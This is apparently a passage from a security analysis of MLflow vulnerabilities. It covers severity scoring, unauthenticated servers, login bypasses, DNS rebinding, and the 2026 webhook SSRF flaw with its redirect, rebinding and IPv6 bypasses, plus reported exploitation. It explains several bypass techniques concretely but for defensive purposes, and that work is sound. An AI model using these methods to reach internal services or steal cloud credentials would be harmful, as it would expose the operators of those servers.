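| CVE-2024-0520 | User loads a dataset | 10.0 | 8.8 | 2.4% |
| CVE-2025-14287 | User launches a model with a hostile image name | 7.5 | 8.8 | 1.5% |
| CVE-2025-15036 | Somebody unpacks an archive | 9.6 | 10.0 | 0.6% |
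| CVE-2025-15379 | Somebody deploys a model | 10.0 | 10.0 | 2.4% |

In this small group, flaws that require a victim to act have slightly higher average scores than the others, from both huntr and the NVD. One reason is that the scorers often rated these flaws as needing no user interaction. Huntr did so for CVE-2024-0520 and the NVD for CVE-2025-15036. Both did so for CVE-2025-15379, as GCVE's *Command Injection in mlflow/mlflow* (2026) shows, but Red Hat counted the user interaction and scored it 9.0.

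The CVSS formula is another reason a flaw that requires a victim to act can still be rated "critical". The most damaging flaws have subscores of 3.9 for ease of attack and 6.0 for damage. If the scope is "changed", the formula gives (3.9 + 6.0) × 1.08, or about 10.7, which CVSS caps at 10. Requiring a victim to act lowers the first subscore to 2.8, but the final score is still 9.6, only 0.4 points lower.

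News reports can give even higher scores. BeyondMachines' *four maximum severity issues reported in mlflow* includes CVE-2024-0520 and CVE-2023-6831 among four flaws scored at 10, although the record for CVE-2023-6831 gives 8.1.

The last column of the table shows the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) score, a statistical estimate of the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. These 2026 scores separate the two groups better, since all four flaws that need a victim are below 3% and two of the three server flaws are far above it. The third, CVE-2023-6976, is the exception, perhaps because its one-line description contains little that an attacker could use. Age may also explain part of the gap between the groups, since attackers have had longer to build tools for the 2023 flaws. The estimates change over time, and SonicWall had earlier quoted 93% for CVE-2023-6018.

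An attacker can also combine the two kinds of flaw. An outsider who can write to an unprotected model registry can add a malicious version of a model that a team already uses. A team member who then loads the newest version has no reason to suspect it, because it comes from the team's own server.

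## Missing authentication, exposed servers and the attacks of 2026

Anyone who can connect to a tracking server that has no login can do almost everything its owners can. They can browse experiments, download models, register new versions and delete runs with ordinary requests, without exploiting a flaw. The lack of a login also makes flaws easier to exploit, because most of the file-reading attacks begin with registering a model, which a working login would limit to people with accounts.

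### How many servers were open

Protect AI counted 867 public MLflow servers when it disclosed CVE-2023-1177 in March 2023. A chart dated 27 April shows more than 1,000. Protect AI called this a 25% increase, which would mean about 1,080 servers. Its post doesn't explain how it counted them, but Constantin, who reported over 800 in March, attributed that figure to Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. MLflow had no login of its own at the time, and almost none of the servers were behind a proxy that required one, so nearly all were open to anyone.

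These counts leave out servers on internal networks, which an attacker can reach after breaking into another machine at the same company. Dan McInerney told Constantin that his contacts at various Fortune 500 companies had all confirmed using MLflow internally.

Exposure of AI software in general appears to have grown. Censys, a company that scans the internet, found more than 294,000 addresses exposing at least one of 43 AI tools in 2026, up from about 183,000 in October 2025, according to eSecurity Planet's *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%*. That total does not show how many of the addresses ran MLflow. SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* reported that MLflow has more than 60 million downloads a month, but Robbie Mueller of the security company ArmorCode warned against using download figures to estimate exposure in Cyber Daily's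 *Patch now! Hackers targeting critical vulnerability in AI engineering platform MLflow* (2026).

### Gaps in the optional login

Switching on the login that MLflow later added did not always keep strangers out. CVE-2023-6014 let an outsider create an account without logging in. By default any account can read everything on the server, so the login gave little protection. The outsider could also use the new account to exploit flaws that require basic rights, such as CVE-2023-6976. MLflow now requires administrator rights to create a user, although a table in its documentation still lists no required permission for that request, probably left over from the older behaviour.

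CVE-2026-2652, reported through huntr, let requests to some MLflow endpoints bypass permission checks. CrowdSec's *MLflow Authentication Bypass (CVE-2026-2652)* explains that MLflow's server combines two web frameworks, Flask for older endpoints and FastAPI for newer ones. A function was supposed to select the permission check for each request to the newer endpoints, but it recognized only one group of addresses. For the others it returned nothing, and MLflow applied no restriction. The flaw affected servers running on uvicorn, the default since version 3.5.0.

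As a result, anyone who could reach the server could list, submit and cancel background jobs. They could also insert false traces, the records that teams use to judge how an AI application behaves. If MLflow had refused every request without a matching rule, forgetting a rule would have locked users out of the new endpoint instead of creating a security hole.

CrowdSec overstates the problem in calling this worse than having no authentication, since the login still covered the older endpoints, including those that serve models. But CrowdSec argues that an administrator who sees a login prompt will assume that the server is protected, and that false assurance did endanger anyone who had put a server on the internet because it had a login.

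MLflow's maintainers patched the flaw on 18 February 2026 and released the fix in version 3.10.0 two days later. However, the GitHub advisory lists 3.11.0 as the first safe version, so 3.11.0 is the more cautious choice.

CVE-2026-0545 covers the same job endpoints and adds the possibility of remote code execution. According to Shodan's *CVE-2026-0545*, remote execution requires an administrator to have enabled job execution and approved at least one job function that does something dangerous, such as running shell commands. The vulnerability has a score of 9.1, although many servers will not meet those conditions. The February patch added the missing login check to these endpoints, so it should have closed this route too.

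In another flaw from the same period, MLflow did not check whether a user uploading a large file in several parts had permission to write to the destination. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-2651* warns that a user with limited rights could overwrite a colleague's model, which might then run code when somebody loads it. huntr assigned the CVE, which has a score of 9.0. OffSeq lists 3.10.0 as the fixed version but also lists a development build numbered 3.10.1 as affected, so administrators should avoid that build.

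A user with few permissions could also steal the server's own keys through CVE-2026-4035. MLflow filled in login details for outside AI services from the server's environment variables, settings that often hold secrets, and sent them to whatever service address the configuration contained. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-4035*, an attacker could obtain Amazon keys this way and would not need an account on a default server. Version 3.11.0 fixed the flaw.

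MLflow created the first administrator account with a password printed in its public documentation, and advised administrators to change it as soon as possible. It also set no limit on login attempts. Zero Day Initiative's *MLflow Use of Default Password Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2026) treats the default password itself as a flaw, CVE-2026-2635, that could lead to code execution. The Zero Day Initiative reported the flaw on 14 October 2025 and published it on 19 February 2026. Its advisory, updated on 20 October 2026, lists 3.16.1 as the fixed version. A team that updated to 3.10.0 in February to repair the login would therefore still have had the known password unless somebody had changed it.

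### Reaching a local server through the browser

CVE-2025-14279 let a hostile website attack an MLflow server even when the server accepted only local connections, which is the default. The website did this through the victim's browser, which runs on the same machine as the server.

Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data. They tell sites apart by name, and the Domain Name System (DNS) translates each name into a numerical address. In a DNS rebinding attack, the attacker controls a website and the DNS answers for its name. After the victim opens the site, the attacker changes the DNS answer to the address that a machine uses for itself. The name is still the same, so the browser lets the page send requests to the local MLflow server and read the replies.

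A browser's request names the site it is addressed to and, in many cases, the site that the page came from. MLflow could have used this information to detect the attack, but versions up to 3.4.0 did not check where requests came from. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-14279* (2026) says that an attacker could read, change and delete experiments, and gives the flaw a score of 8.1.

Version 3.5.0 fixed it by accepting only requests addressed to the local machine or to private network addresses, unless an administrator allows other names. MLflow's *Protect Your Tracking Server from Network Exposure* adds that, by default, the only web pages that can make requests are those served from the local machine. These protections are missing if an administrator runs MLflow with the options for gunicorn or waitress, two alternatives to uvicorn. They also don't replace a login, because an attacker who connects directly,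 without a browser, can put any name in the request.

Attackers have used this method against similar software. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) reported in August that attackers were exploiting a flaw in Ray, a framework for running machine-learning work on many machines. Developers could let an attacker run code on their machines just by visiting a malicious website or one with a compromised advertisement. The US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies three days to fix the flaw.

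### The webhook flaw and its bypass

In August 2026, attackers exploited a flaw in MLflow's webhooks. A webhook is a web address that the server notifies when something happens, such as a new model being registered. A team might use one to start an automated test. When a user tests a webhook, the server sends it a sample message and shows the user the reply.

CVE-2026-2393, reported through huntr, is a server-side request forgery vulnerability. MLflow did not check where users told it to send messages, so a user could make the server send a message to an internal address, such as that of the cloud metadata service.

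GitLab's *CVE-2026-2393* (2026) almost certainly lists the wrong fixed version, 3.9.0. According to MLflow's own advisory on the later bypass, reprinted in Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-64849*, the address check first appeared in 3.10.0. An administrator who followed GitLab's entry and upgraded only to 3.9.0 would not have had the check.

The new check required an HTTPS URL, looked up the IP addresses for its hostname and rejected the webhook if any of them was not public. MLflow repeated the check just before sending each message. Attackers could still bypass it in two ways, tracked as CVE-2026-64849.

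The more reliable way was to use a redirect, a reply that directs the sender to a different address. The attacker set up a public web server, which passed the check, and had it redirect MLflow to an internal address. MLflow followed the redirect without checking the new address. If the attacker had used the test feature, MLflow then showed them the internal service's reply, which could contain temporary cloud credentials. With certain kinds of redirect, MLflow also resent its original message to the internal service, so an attacker could trigger actions there, such as shutting down a program.

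The second way was another form of DNS rebinding, aimed at the server instead of a browser. MLflow looked up the name once for the check and again when it connected. An attacker who changed the DNS answer between the two lookups could pass the check with a public address and then have MLflow connect to an internal one. CVE-2024-1558 also involved MLflow checking one value and using another.

Since version 3.15.0, MLflow has checked the address it has actually connected to before sending data. Each redirect opens a new connection, so the check covers redirects too. This fixed both bypasses but depended on MLflow recognizing every internal address. Researchers reported four more bypasses that used IPv6, the newer address format, which can contain an older IPv4 address. MLflow did not decode the IPv4 address, so it treated some internal addresses as public. Version 3.16.0 fixed this, and Endor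 Labs recommends it for networks that use IPv6 or translate between IPv6 and IPv4.

| MLflow version | Check on the webhook's address | What could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3.0 to before 3.10.0 | None | Any internal address |
| 3.10.0 to before 3.15.0 | Before sending the message | Redirects and changed DNS answers |
| 3.15.0 | On every connection | Some internal addresses in IPv6 form |
| 3.16.0 | On every connection, after decoding IPv6 | None of the reported bypasses |

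The original CVE description called the test endpoint "unauthenticated", which could suggest that the flaw bypassed MLflow's login. A later version, in Rapid7 (2026), clarifies that an attacker needs a valid account if the built-in login is on, and needs no credentials only if authentication is off.

That difference also explains much of the gap between the scores. CVE-2026-2393 was scored 7.1 on the assumption that the attacker has an account and that the harm stays within MLflow. CVE-2026-64849 was scored 9.3 without either assumption, and its other ratings are the same. The first flaw probably deserved the higher score too, since a default server has no accounts and the attack is meant to reach other systems.

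### Attacks in July and August 2026

A GitHub user, freeman-bb, reported the webhook bypass privately on 12 June 2026. Another user, AUTHENSOR, found it independently and described it in a public report on 26 June. GitHub, rather than huntr, assigned the CVE number. The CVE record appeared on 17 August, more than seven weeks after the flaw became visible on MLflow's public issue list.

The security company watchTowr said that attackers began exploiting the flaw within hours of the CVE assignment and were targeting cloud credentials. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 19 August, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *MLflow security advisory (AV26-832)* (2026) confirmed this the same day. US federal agencies had until 2 September to fix it, according to The DropTimes' *Actively Exploited MLflow Flaw Can Expose Cloud Credentials*.

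watchTowr's evidence came from honeypots, which are decoy servers that record attacks. Yordan Ganchev, a threat intelligence specialist at the company, told Cyber Daily that attackers were trying to extract secrets from well-known internal addresses. This is good evidence of what they wanted, but a honeypot cannot show that anyone lost real credentials.

Rescana's *Active Exploitation of MLflow SSRF Vulnerability (CVE-2026-64849) Enables Cloud Credential Theft* claims that several organizations traced break-ins to their MLflow servers, and that attackers used stolen credentials to mine cryptocurrency or create new accounts. Neither watchTowr's statements nor CISA's listing identifies a victim, so Rescana's claim needs better support. Still, some thefts likely succeeded, given how easy the attack was and how many servers have run without a login. The damage would depend on the permissions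 of the stolen credentials, as Mueller pointed out.

CrowdSec recorded the first attempt to exploit CVE-2026-2652, a gap in MLflow's login, on 20 July. It then recorded 352 attack signals from 129 internet addresses over 17 days, with the highest daily volume at the end. It may have missed earlier attempts, because the CVE had been public since 15 May and its detection rule had been running only since 24 June. CrowdSec classed 79% of the attempts as efforts to take over infrastructure and 5% as data theft. These percentages are less reliable than the counts, because the public test for the flaw is a single request for a list of jobs, which reveals little about the sender's plans.

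Attackers also target old flaws. GCVE includes honeypot data on CVE-2023-1177 from the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that monitors attacks. Shadowserver first saw an attempt to exploit the flaw on 14 October 2023. It was still seeing attempts on 6 September 2026, when it counted 75 connections, three and a half years after MLflow fixed the flaw. Trying an old attack takes almost no effort, so the attempts don't prove that many vulnerable servers remain. A separate entry from July 2025 lists successful exploitation but identifies no victims, and CISA had not added the flaw to its catalogue.

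### Private networks or safer defaults

CrowdSec advises that "MLflow does not belong on the public internet". An older version of MLflow's tracking server guide also advised against opening a server on a public network. The current guide tells administrators who open a server to list the host names it should accept. For production, it recommends adding encryption and a login through a proxy server or a virtual private network (VPN), which admits only approved users. MLflow directs readers who need a "highly secure" server to the managed service that Databricks sells.

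The argument for leaving this to operators is that MLflow is closed by default, so somebody has to open it deliberately. Keeping a server on a private network would also have blocked nearly all the direct attacks from the internet described here, including those on flaws that nobody had yet found. An administrator protecting a server today should start there. In 2023, McInerney similarly recommended a separate part of the internal network and a proxy with a password, but he noted that users could still download each other's models.

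Opening an MLflow server to outside connections is a routine step. MLflow's guide says this is typically necessary in a Docker container or on Kubernetes, two common ways of running server software, and the person doing it may only want colleagues to connect. CrowdSec found that 34% of the organizations targeted through CVE-2026-2652 were small offices, where there may be no security specialist to catch the mistake. CVE-2025-14279 affected people who had never opened their server, and those who switched on the login were still vulnerable because of its gaps and default password.

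Requiring a login on every installation would inconvenience people testing MLflow alone on a laptop and could break existing scripts. MLflow could avoid most of these problems by requiring a login only when an administrator opens the server to other machines, and by letting teams that already use a proxy explicitly opt out. The host checks added in 3.5.0 work similarly, since they need no setup on a laptop but an administrator has to configure them for a shared server.
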